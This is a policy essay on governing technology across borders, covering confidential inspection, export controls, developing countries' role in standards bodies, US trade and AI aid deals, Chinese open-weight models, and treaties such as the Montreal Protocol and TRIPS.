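A government can examine a secret technology without publishing it, as Britain did with Huawei. From 2010, staff with British security clearance read the source code of Huawei's network equipment at a centre that Huawei owned and paid for. A board led by a senior British official later oversaw the work. The staff found poor engineering, such as a product whose software contained 70 full copies of one security library, in four different versions. They also had trouble confirming that British networks ran the code they had read. In 2019 the board reported publicly that it could offer only limited assurance.

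American policy then undermined the arrangement. In 2020 British security officials concluded that new American export controls on chips would force Huawei to use parts they could not vouch for, and the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Confidential inspection of AI would raise a similar problem, since a developer can alter a model the day after the inspectors leave, so the model in use may not be the one they inspected.

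Inspectors who stay on site can deal with that better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at each operating nuclear power plant, and moves them on after several years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. They can read documents that the public can't, and the commission publishes their reports without the protected details. This is much closer to what von Schomberg's citizens lacked than publishing the contracts would have been. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Legal backing matters, because a nuclear operator that turned its inspectors away would risk its licence. Britain began with voluntary promises of access from AI developers, and Jones and colleagues concluded from the results that disclosure has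 to be mandatory.

Government evaluators may not be impartial, because their government may want the company to succeed. Officials who believe that national security depends on keeping as large a lead as possible have a reason to overlook faults that would delay their own country's best model. Other countries would have to trust the evaluators. A Kenyan regulator could read their published summary but probably could not send its own staff to San Francisco, and a trade agreement might forbid it from demanding the model's source code.

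In Minab, the government's own conduct was in question, so evaluators who report to the government would not be enough. The Netherlands used an independent commission to investigate a 2015 Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, that killed at least 70 civilians. In January 2025 the commission criticised both the planning of the strike and what ministers had told parliament. It also found that the Dutch military had too little insight into the American intelligence behind the strike. A country can therefore investigate its own part in an attack and still be unable to examine what an ally has withheld. This will happen more often as allies buy each other's targeting software.

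### Responsible innovation for export controls

In *Reforming Export Control Regimes*, published in *Global Policy*, Blumfelde (2026) proposes applying the methods of responsible innovation to export controls. Export control regimes are groups of countries that agree on common lists of sensitive goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, covers conventional arms and products with both civilian and military uses. Blumfelde argues that these regimes suit physical goods and slow-moving innovation but cope badly with technologies such as AI. Blumfelde would keep the existing regimes but add forward-looking risk assessment, regular reviews and organised consultation with people outside government.

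The Huawei listing is an example of where this might help. The Bureau of Industry and Security took five years and issued four exemptions before American engineers could speak freely enough in standards meetings. If the bureau had consulted 3GPP and its members earlier, it would probably have found the problem before the ban took effect, and with a yearly review it could have fixed its narrow definition of a standards body long before 2024.

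A better forecast of a new technology's dangers may still not produce agreement in the export control regimes to control it, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. For that reason, countries have increasingly acted alone or in small groups, as the United States did with its November 2026 rule on remote use of chips. Consultation would also attract companies first, since they have the most money at stake and can pay people to attend. Blumfelde proposes consulting non-state actors, and Kenya belongs to none of the main regimes, so a Kenyan battery firm might get a hearing on controls that affect it while the Kenyan government did not.

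## Who writes the standards, and why countries without the technology adopt them

Kenya belongs to none of the main export control regimes, but like most developing countries it is a member of ISO and ITU. These countries seldom have engineers who can draft a standard or persuade a committee to reject one, so they use standards that other countries wrote. Some governments adopt these standards because a trade agreement requires it. Elsewhere, the standards come with subsidised or donated technology, or with an AI model that is free to download.

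### Seats, posts and proposals

SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run together, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national standards bodies, while ITU's are mainly governments and 3GPP's are mostly companies, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Body | Members | Leadership posts | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 33% of 75 national members are developing countries (2025) | China and South Africa hold 2 of 19 (2025) | Editors from China and India ran 2 of 11 projects (2020) |
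| ITU's standards arm | About two-thirds of 194 governments | China, Egypt, India and Mexico chaired 4 of 11 study groups (2022–2024) | Chinese companies stood out in several fields (2000–2022) |
| 3GPP | China alone had 185 of 764 (2021) | China alone held 20, the United States 12 (2021) | 109 Chinese organisations work on 6G |

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee has 49 participating members, which are expected to vote, and 26 observers, which can comment. The plan does not show how many of the observers are developing countries. The United States and Ireland each have four of the 19 posts, Japan has three, and developing countries other than China have one. Ireland has only about five million people, but many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, which suggests that industry matters more than population. ISO lists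 the committee's American chairman as serving until the end of 2027.

Only members can read SC 42's working documents, so outsiders cannot see who proposes what. The best substitute is the list of project editors, who turn hundreds of comments into a text. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for 11 projects, of which four had British editors and none had an editor from Africa or Latin America (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The 25 participating members listed for a meeting of SC 42's parent committee in São Paulo in May 2026 included only two from Africa, Nigeria and South Africa, and one from Latin America, Brazil, which was the host (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Peru attended as an observer.

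China accounts for much of the apparent influence of developing countries. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC, while American engagement has levelled off or declined. China is just as prominent in 3GPP, according to a 2021 count of members and posts by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. GreyB, a patent analytics firm, counts 109 Chinese organisations in the 6G discussions, more than from any other region. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reports that Indian companies have also become much more active, though Western companies still make up the largest share of 3GPP's members.

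Companies can join 3GPP only through regional partners, such as ATIS in the United States, and there are none in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. A Kenyan phone maker would have to join through a foreign body, such as the European one. In 2025 members held elections for 3GPP's 18 chairs and 38 vice-chairs, and 3GPP reported that most were decided by the end of the year. Candidates need employers who will pay them to do the job.

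ITU spreads its posts more widely because governments choose the leaders of its study groups. Global Partners Digital (2024), a digital rights organisation, says they choose by compromise and consensus, with attention to regional balance. But some vice-chairs do not attend, and ITU's report on its standards work from 2022 to 2024 has an appendix on them. ITU's *Resolution 74* (2024) aims to get more companies from developing countries to join the work. In January 2026 South Africa submitted a paper on the participation of developing countries' governments, which ITU lists as *Contribution on Participation in Plenary Deliberations and Decision-Making by Developing Countries* (2026).

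AI governance initiatives outside the standards bodies have narrower membership. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven prominent initiatives, which included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Only seven countries had joined all of them, the most possible because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count also left out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that several Latin American governments have built on that recommendation.

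Okolo and Raji also note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but none of them had signed it by July 2025.

### What a seat costs

In 2025 the World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies. According to the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, the average high-income country sent 525 delegates to ISO committee meetings in 2024, and the average low-income country sent nine. A few very active countries pull these averages up. The median low-income country sent one delegate. Only 13 of the 24 low-income members replied, and those that didn't are probably even less active.

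Low-income countries mostly join standards committees for industries they have. They make up 13.1% of members on ISO's food and agriculture committees but 1.4% on its information technology committees. The survey cannot show how much of that gap comes from other countries withholding technology and how much from poverty, small markets or a sensible choice of priorities.

Travel is the most obvious cost of taking part, and ISO and ITU cover it for some delegates from developing countries. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core standards, is a rough test of how much travel matters, because anyone can join and it takes decisions by email. In 2024, 80% of its 7,831 participants came from Europe and North America. Participation also takes time that travel funding does not cover. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on the work, and the organisation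 estimates that people need 15 to 20 years to understand its processes well.

To use invented figures, suppose the Kenyan battery maker assigns an engineer to a three-year project on a safety standard. Two trips a year at $4,000 each, plus nine hours a week of her time worth $4,500 a year, come to $37,500 over the project. If the firm sells 30,000 cells in that period, the work adds $1.25 to the cost of each one. A German engineer might cost three times as much, but for a firm selling 100 million cells, the expense is about a tenth of a cent per cell. A better standard would also help every battery maker in a hot country, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it.

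Private companies supply 57% of delegates from high-income countries but only 20% of those from low-income countries, where governments fill some of the gap by sending their own staff. Nearly half of the delegates from low-income countries work for the national standards body. An official who covers many subjects can report what a committee decided, but can rarely show, for example, that a test fails at 40°C.

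Adding more countries to standards committees would probably slow them only slightly. The World Bank finds that each additional country is associated with about three more days of work, whatever that country's income. At that rate, twenty more countries would add about two months to a process that takes ISO's information technology committees 2.3 years on average.

### Mexico's nanotechnology committee

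Mexico has shown how little a full member can contribute. Its national committee on nanotechnology standards wrote voluntary Mexican standards and prepared the country's votes in ISO's nanotechnology committee. Nanotechnology uses particles so small that a familiar substance may behave differently, and some may be toxic. Two researchers attended the national committee's monthly meetings from March 2012 to December 2014 and read its minutes and working papers. They asked which participants had the means to influence a decision and which of them used it.

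By 2014 the committee had 34 member institutions, with academics and companies making up 35% each and government 21%. None of the academics specialised in the toxicity of nanomaterials. The labour ministry and the health regulator were not members, although the committee discussed workplace safety and labelling. The committee's rules, which the economy ministry took six years to issue, allowed civil society groups to join, but none did.

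The committee spent most of its time on ISO's agenda, reading long drafts, preparing votes and translating finished standards into Spanish. Scientists did most of this work but showed little interest in proposing standards, and their employers did not pay for them to attend ISO's meetings. Only the companies proposed standards, one on measuring nanoparticles in liquids and one on how well nanoparticles kill bacteria on ceramic surfaces. Mexico had published seven standards by the time the study appeared, most of them on terminology.

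The researchers called this "subordinated governance", in which a less developed country adopts rules that powerful countries wrote to suit themselves, without examining its own needs. They considered Mexico subordinate both to ISO and to the United States, with which it had agreed to harmonise its approach to nanotechnology.

The observations don't fully support the label. The researchers studied one committee in one country and compared it with no other. They did not identify an ISO standard that suited Mexico badly, or show that a Mexican one would have protected workers better. They have strong evidence of a lack of scrutiny, but only weak evidence that it did harm. Nobody had kept the technology from Mexico, either. Companies joined partly to learn about new production methods, recent patents and foreign rules from the committee's papers, so membership brought them a little technology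 transfer. Mexico's ministries could also have sent a toxicologist to the committee without anyone's permission.

### What Malaysia signed

A trade agreement can bring in standards much faster than a committee. On 26 October 2025 Donald Trump and Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister, signed the *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Malaysia wanted relief from American tariffs. The United States kept its rate on most Malaysian goods at 19%, down from the 24% Trump had announced in April. It also exempted 1,711 product types making up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Stock's *Malaysia and the United States*. Stock gives the original rate as 47%, but that was the White House's figure for what Malaysia charged on American goods.

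Article 2.2 requires Malaysia to let in American goods that comply with American or international standards, without further testing or certification. Under WTO rules, governments are already supposed to base their regulations on international standards, many of which Malaysia can vote on. Article 2.2 gives the same status to American national standards and regulations, on which Malaysia has no vote. The United States made no matching promise about Malaysian standards.

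If Malaysia adopted a tougher fire test for batteries than the American one, it could make Chinese importers and its own manufacturers take the test before selling a cell, but it could not require the same of American companies. Malaysian firms would bear a cost that American competitors avoided, and would presumably lobby against the test. The article therefore discourages Malaysia from writing stricter rules without forbidding them. It applies to goods, so it has little bearing on an AI model supplied over the internet.

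Under Article 3.3, Malaysia must consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement jeopardises "essential U.S. interests", a phrase the text does not define. If Malaysia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that threatens those interests and talks fail, Article 5.3 lets the United States end its agreement with Malaysia and restore the higher tariff. For farm products, Article 2.3 bars Malaysia from agreements with other countries that contain unscientific or preferential technical standards, or that otherwise put American exports at a disadvantage.

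Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over technology, production processes, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Several Asian governments once used such requirements to get foreign companies to teach local ones. The exceptions are fairly generous, though. Companies can still agree to share source code in commercial contracts, and the state can require changes to software that breaks the law. Regulators and courts can demand code for a specific investigation, and there are further exceptions for critical infrastructure and financial supervision. The article does not cover government procurement, so a Malaysian city buying electric buses could ask the American supplier to train local battery engineers, but the government could not demand this of an American company that wanted to open a battery plant.

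Malaysia's most demanding obligations are in Article 5.2. It would have to align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from supplying what American companies may not. It would also cooperate to restrict its citizens' dealings with organisations on the Entity List, such as Huawei. If Malaysia copied the American controls without the exemptions for standards meetings, its engineers could be as reluctant to speak in meetings with Huawei's engineers as the Americans were in 2019. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own controls. Thirteen months after the signing, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia.

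None of these articles has taken effect. Article 7.2 requires each government to notify the other that it has completed its legal procedures, and Malaysia never ratified the agreement. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The following month Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void".

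Stock considers that a formal exit, but notes that Johari and Anwar have both left renegotiation open. The United States has also kept up pressure by other means. In March it began investigating Malaysia over excess factory capacity and forced labour, under a law that allows new tariffs. If talks resume, the 2025 text is the obvious place to start.

Other countries accepted similar terms. Cambodia signed an agreement on the same day as Malaysia, with much the same commitments on American standards and export controls. Indonesia agreed in July 2025 to admit cars built to American safety and emissions standards, and to accept American approvals of medicines and medical devices. The European Union got better terms, as it and the United States said in a joint statement of August 2025 that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. The EU has a larger market to bargain with, and its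 officials write standards that American exporters need to meet.

### Packages and credits

The United States also hopes that countries will adopt its standards along with its products. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to get "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. It created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government helps finance and promote the packages it chooses.

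The governance models are much vaguer than the technical standards. The order requires measures to secure the exported systems against attack, but it does not require exporters to test how those systems treat the buyer's citizens. A country that wanted such tests would have to write and enforce its own.

Donations can have a similar effect without any official plan. For decades after the Second World War, rich countries commonly gave aid on condition that recipients spend it on the donor's goods, a requirement that the OECD estimated could raise project costs by 15% to 30%. Members of the OECD's aid committee have spent decades moving away from this practice. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, warns that AI could bring it back in a subtler form. In January the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in money, technology and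 support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. In May Anthropic and the foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other fields. Anthropic's half is technical support and credits for its own model, Claude.

Suppose a ministry uses a supplier's service on free credits for three years, after which the supplier charges $1 million a year. A rival offers an equivalent service for $700,000 a year, but rewriting the software, repeating the safety checks and retraining staff would cost $1.5 million, which the ministry would need five years to recover. The ministry has no contractual obligation to stay, but by then the first supplier's data formats and ways of working have become its standard without any official choosing them as such.

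The figures are invented, and George offers no case of a ministry that tried to leave and could not. The evidence so far concerns unpublished terms. Anthropic has had a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government since February 2026, but the public announcement does not specify prices after the credits run out, data handling, or the right to leave. A Gates Foundation director told Reuters that governments' fear of being tied to one supplier had shaped the foundation's project with Anthropic, which will publish its African language data openly.

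Some American aid agreements also include terms on data sharing. A health agreement with Kenya, worth about $2.5 billion over five years, provides for American access to Kenyan health information systems. In October 2026, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the government to proceed while a legal challenge continued. According to George, Uganda's agreement gives American officials real-time access to nine national health databases for seven years, though it calls for personal identifiers to be removed. The United States had signed health agreements with 34 countries by August. The data-sharing terms in such agreements are rules of conduct that the recipients accepted in a negotiation over money.

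### Models that cost nothing

A country can avoid suppliers' credits by using an open-weight model. The best of these are now Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Okolo and Raji write that models from well-resourced companies in the Global North become de facto standards that other countries have to use whatever their needs. Chinese companies now compete for that position, with the advantage that users can run their models on local computers and keep them if relations with the developer or its government deteriorate.

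Even American companies with access to the strongest closed models have adopted Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that companies chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt, and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

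The House report concerns companies in the United States, and the evidence from developing countries is patchier. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, and the number of people using DeepSeek is weak evidence of how many companies build on its models. Individual projects are better evidence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, adapted Qwen to make models that handle 31 of the country's languages. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages. Earlier versions were built on American models.

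A widely used model is not a standard in the way 5G is, since two clinics with different models can still exchange patient records. Programmers can also often switch models by changing a few lines of code, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and many other developers let programs communicate with their models in a format that OpenAI introduced. The de facto technical standard is therefore partly American even where the model is Chinese. But an organisation that has trained a model further on its own data would have to repeat that training and its safety checks, which is presumably why the House chairs speak of years. Sunbird AI could reuse its Ugandan texts with a new model but not the parameters it has already trained.

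### Whether the makers' norms come too

A model's answers reflect some of its developer's values. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims four times as often as the American models it tested. The office is part of a government that wants buyers to choose American models, but other researchers have also found that Chinese models avoid or distort subjects that Beijing censors.

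American models also lean toward certain values. In a study published in 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with surveys of people's values in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer like a person from a particular country, the match improved for 71% to 81% of those places. The defaults therefore matter, but users who notice them can change some of them.

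Open weights allow larger changes. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to discuss subjects censored in China. Someone could use the same method to remove a model's refusal to help with a crime. Retraining takes skilled staff, though, and an organisation has to notice a bias before correcting it. Few people in a Ugandan clinic would ask an AI medical assistant about Taiwan, and a bias in its advice on contraception or mental illness would be harder to spot.

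Standards for responsible conduct spread much less easily than a model's answers, because a file of parameters doesn't contain the procedures that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Alibaba and DeepSeek also disclose little about how their models were trained and tested, so a ministry that downloads one has to use it without knowing much about either. The ministry also has to decide for itself who is responsible for errors and how patients can complain. Customers of a closed model at least have a contract and the supplier's rules on use, which the supplier can enforce by cutting off access.

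Ministries may welcome that independence, but it lasts only as long as the version they have is good enough. Alibaba has no obligation to publish its next model. If it didn't, a government that had built its services on Qwen would have to stay with an ageing model, pay for a new one or retrain a competitor's.

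## Have agreements that trade technology for common rules worked?

Treaties have sometimes given poorer countries a promise they can hold richer ones to, whereas a ministry that builds its services on Qwen has no claim on Alibaba. In these treaties, rich countries offer technology, money or medicines in return for everyone following a common rule on the ozone layer, patents or new viruses. The four main agreements of this kind differ in what they offer, who pays, and what a poorer country can do if the promise is not kept.

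| Agreement | Promise to poorer countries | Who pays | Remedy if the promise fails | Have poorer countries accepted the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, as amended in 1990 | Money and technology to replace ozone-destroying chemicals | Rich countries, through a fund | They can report that they are unable to comply, which delays any action against them | Yes, all of them |
| TRIPS Article 66.2, 1994 | Incentives for firms to transfer technology to least developed countries | Rich countries, in amounts they choose | A WTO complaint, which nobody has brought | They are exempt from most of TRIPS until 2034 |
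| WTO vaccine decision, 2022 | Easier compulsory licences for Covid-19 vaccines | The manufacturer, through royalties | None | TRIPS already bound most of them |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | A share of vaccines, and technology on agreed terms | Drug companies and governments | Under negotiation | It is not yet open for signature |

### The ozone treaty and its fund

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut them back. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year got ten extra years to do so. India and China still did not join. They had few refrigerators and expected to need many more, and Indian firms had only just paid for the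 technology to make CFCs. If both countries had expanded production, they could have undone much of what the rich countries achieved.

Governments improved the terms in London in 1990. Article 10 of the amended treaty set up the Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries contribute according to the scale they use for the UN budget. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching, so if a refrigerator maker has to spend $1 million on equipment it would not otherwise have bought, the fund can cover it. Seven rich and seven developing countries run the fund. If they have to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group.

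In Article 10A, on technology, each government promised to take every practicable step to get the best substitutes to developing countries quickly, on "fair and most favourable conditions". Members also acknowledged in the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply depends on both promises. A country that finds the money or technology inadequate can notify the other members, who may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced a penalty, because members agreed not to trade in the chemicals with them.

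Both funding and the threat of trade restrictions drew countries into the Montreal Protocol. *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies by Jha and Hoffmann for UNCTAD, gives figures up to 1998. Thailand imported all its CFCs and would have lost its suppliers if it had stayed out, so it joined in 1989. South Korea made its own CFCs, but the treaty's controls covered about 42% of its electronics exports. India sold mostly at home, so it had less to fear from a trade ban. It joined in 1992, after rich countries agreed to add $80 million to the fund for India and China.

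### What Indian firms were asked to pay for HFC-134a

Refrigerator and car makers mostly replaced CFCs with a gas called HFC-134a. India's CFC producers wanted to make it, since they would otherwise lose their customers at home and abroad. For one of the UNCTAD case studies, Jayashree Watal, an Indian expert on intellectual property, interviewed companies and industry associations about the producers' attempts.

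A multinational asked one Indian producer for $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a. As alternatives, it suggested a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or limits on exports of the gas from India. The Indian company rejected both alternatives. Indian producers had estimated that the highest sensible fee was $8 million, assuming that HFC-134a would sell for $4.50 a kilogram. By 1997 the price had fallen to $3, and they cut their estimate to $2 million. They had paid $1.5 million for their CFC technology a few years earlier.

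By these estimates, whether the fee was worth paying depended heavily on the size of the factory. The producers wanted to recover the fee within five years. If a fall of $1.50 a kilogram cut what they would pay by $6 million, they must have expected to sell about 4 million kilograms in that time, or 800 tonnes a year, ignoring interest. A $25 million fee spread over those sales comes to $6.25 a kilogram, more than twice the market price. At 5,000 tonnes a year, it would come to $1 a kilogram. An Indian factory was unlikely to grow that large without exporting, and the supplier wanted to limit exports.

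Watal heard mainly from disappointed buyers. Advisers to the World Bank had estimated the fee at between $10 million and $25 million, so the asking price was at the top of their range. *A case of myopia?*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, gives the same $25 million and $8 million, in words close enough to Watal's to suggest a single source. Still, a seller that would rather own the buyer or keep it out of export markets is evidently worried about competition as well as the cost of its research. Watal found the same reluctance over a gas for fire extinguishers, whose owner would deal with Indian firms only through joint ventures it controlled.

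Article 10A was little help. Governments had made the promise, but companies owned the patents and trade secrets, and no government compelled its companies to sell or paid them to lower the price. The Multilateral Fund would pay only one technology fee per country for each substitute. Its donors would finance Indian research only if India promised never to ask for money to buy technology in the same sector, which India thought too risky because the research might fail.

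So two producers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, turned to the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology in Hyderabad, which began work on its own process in 1993–94 and planned to have it ready for commercial use by the end of 1998. SRF eventually made the gas. Cooling Post's *Second Indian firm to pilot R1234yf* credits SRF with developing the technology in India in the mid-1990s, and the IFC, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, describes the company as the only Indian manufacturer, using its own process. India got the technology because it had a capable laboratory and firms that could afford years of research, and few other members of the treaty had either.

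The fund gave much more money to companies that closed plants. India secured $82 million for ending CFC production, including $80 million for the four producers, according to *A case of myopia?*. That is more than three times what the multinational had asked for its technology. Donors were paying to end CFCs and had no particular interest in who made the replacement.

### How far developing countries complied

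Developing countries gave up CFCs by 2010, as the Montreal Protocol required, apart from small amounts for asthma inhalers and a few other uses. Every member of the UN has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 98% of the ozone-destroying chemicals they used in 1990. Even the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi research group that accuses chemical companies of profiting from the treaty, concedes in its presentation *HFC* that "Phase out happened".

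Most of the technology came through channels other than Article 10A. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, finds that the phase-out was faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected, largely because of unusual ways of passing on technology. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* recounts that large electronics companies formed a cooperative soon after 1987 to share methods of cleaning circuit boards without CFCs. These companies made their money from computers and telephones, so they lost nothing by sharing the methods, whereas the chemical companies that refused Indian buyers were selling the substitute itself.

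In other industries the substitute was cheap. Indian makers of flexible foam could switch to methylene chloride, which cost less than CFCs, and makers of insecticide sprays had begun to change before India joined. *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), from the American environmental institute IGSD, argues that patents have historically not stopped developing countries from producing substitutes, because the ten extra years often outlasted the patents. That does not fit HFC-134a, whose patents Watal expected to last beyond the 2010 deadline, but it is a fair account of many of the other substitutes.

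The refusal over HFC-134a still had a cost. Down To Earth's *The gas game* describes developing countries moving instead to HCFCs, older chemicals that harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and governments then had to phase those out too. The magazine had wrongly warned Indian companies that they would get no money for this second change. The Multilateral Fund allocated nearly $20 million to help India's foam industry give up one HCFC. Of 204 eligible firms, 160 received help and 44 managed without it, and India ended its use of the chemical by 2020. The firms had been using about 3,300 tonnes a year, so the funding came to roughly $6 for each kilogram of annual use.

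The worst known breach occurred in China, which had accepted the fund's money. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise, or more, to eastern China. Foam makers there had apparently gone back to the chemical because it was cheaper. China tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Scientists could detect the breach without company records because they could measure the gas in the air.

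### A duty to offer incentives

TRIPS has no fund. Article 66.2 requires developed countries to offer their firms incentives to transfer technology to least developed countries, but each country chooses which incentives to offer. Suppose the German battery firm could train a factory's staff in Tanzania, which is on the UN list, at a cost of $2 million, and would earn $1.5 million in fees. A tax credit of $600,000 would turn its $500,000 loss into a $100,000 profit. Germany could meet its duty with that credit or with a much cheaper incentive.

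Since 2003 developed countries have had to report each year on what they do. WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) covers the latest review, in November. Members highlighted knowledge-sharing platforms, workshops on intellectual property, and programmes on cybersecurity, digital health records and fish farming. A fish-farming course may well teach a skill people can use at once, and a workshop on patent law mostly helps a country run its patent office, but neither is obviously an incentive to a company.

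Suerie Moon, a scholar of global health policy, reviewed 292 programmes and policies that governments had reported between 1999 and 2007. Only about 22% of them both targeted least developed countries and involved technology transfer. The others were for developing countries in general or were a different kind of aid. The true share could be lower, because Moon had to rely on the governments' own descriptions, which seldom show whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway. The WTO's new tool for searching the reports will make such counts easier to repeat, but it cannot supply information that governments leave out.

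A least developed country could bring a WTO complaint that a rich country had failed to meet its obligation, but none has. The only WTO complaint by a least developed country on any subject was Bangladesh's in 2004, against Indian duties on batteries. Winning would achieve little, because the WTO's final sanction is permission to withdraw trade benefits from the loser, and higher Tanzanian tariffs, for example, would barely affect Germany.

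Both sides have so far given little, since least developed countries do not have to apply most of TRIPS. In 2026, Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt and India drafted a ministerial declaration that would have the WTO's TRIPS Council examine how the agreement could help technology reach developing countries (Kanth, 2026, *Broad support for Bangladesh, Colombia, India on TRIPS NVSC issue*, Third World Network). It would also have the Council finish its first review of how members have carried out TRIPS, which was due to begin in 2000.

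### The vaccine decision of June 2022

India and South Africa proposed suspending much of TRIPS during the pandemic, but the decision that WTO ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 was far narrower. For five years, a developing country may let a company make a patented Covid-19 vaccine without the owner's consent. The government does not have to seek an ordinary licence first, and it can act by executive order if its law has no procedure for compulsory licences. It can also waive the usual requirement to supply mainly the domestic market, so a factory in Senegal could export its whole output to other developing countries. The owner still receives payment, which the government may reduce because the purpose is humanitarian.

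The decision does not require anyone to reveal trade secrets, although secrecy had delayed the WHO's mRNA centre in South Africa more than patents had. Ministers also gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the decision to tests and treatments, but never agreed.

By early 2024 no government had notified the WTO that it was using the decision. At the November 2026 meeting one member blamed "bureaucratic burdens" for its limited use, and others thought it had come too late, according to the WTO's account. Defenders of patents noted that strong protection had helped companies to develop vaccines so quickly, and preferred to study voluntary licences. Lack of use does not settle the argument, because by June 2022 the world had more Covid vaccine than it could use, and governments would have had no reason to start a factory even if the procedure had been easy.

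The older arrangement for supplying medicines to countries without factories, which began as a waiver in 2003, gives a better idea of how hard the procedure is to use. It has been used to completion only once, when the Canadian company Apotex sent HIV medicine to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. The first shipment came more than a year after Rwanda notified the WTO of its plans in July 2007, although Apotex already had a product. The company complained that the process was too complicated to repeat. The 2022 decision is simpler, but it expires in June 2027 and covers only one disease.

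### Vaccines in return for virus samples

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO. It had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford. Researchers needed the samples to track changes in the virus, so Indonesia had something that rich countries wanted badly.

WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic flu in 2011. A vaccine company that wants flu virus samples from the WHO's network signs a contract, typically promising to donate, or reserve at affordable prices, at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in the next flu pandemic. Drug and diagnostics companies also pay the WHO a total of $28 million a year towards preparing for one. The WHO has contracts with the large flu vaccine makers, and countries have continued to share samples. But the promises are untested because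 there has been no flu pandemic since, and in 2021 several governments blocked exports of Covid vaccines despite manufacturers' promises to others.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this idea to other diseases. Under Article 12, participating companies would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. In return, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences.

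The wording on technology transfer is much softer. Governments are to promote it "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", so a company could refuse to teach its process without putting anyone in breach. Another article may matter more in practice, because it requires governments to develop policies on attaching conditions, such as licences for other manufacturers, to research they fund. A government that finances a vaccine can insist on sharing before it pays, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to do so.

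The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex that sets out how the exchange of pathogens for vaccines will work, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. They missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

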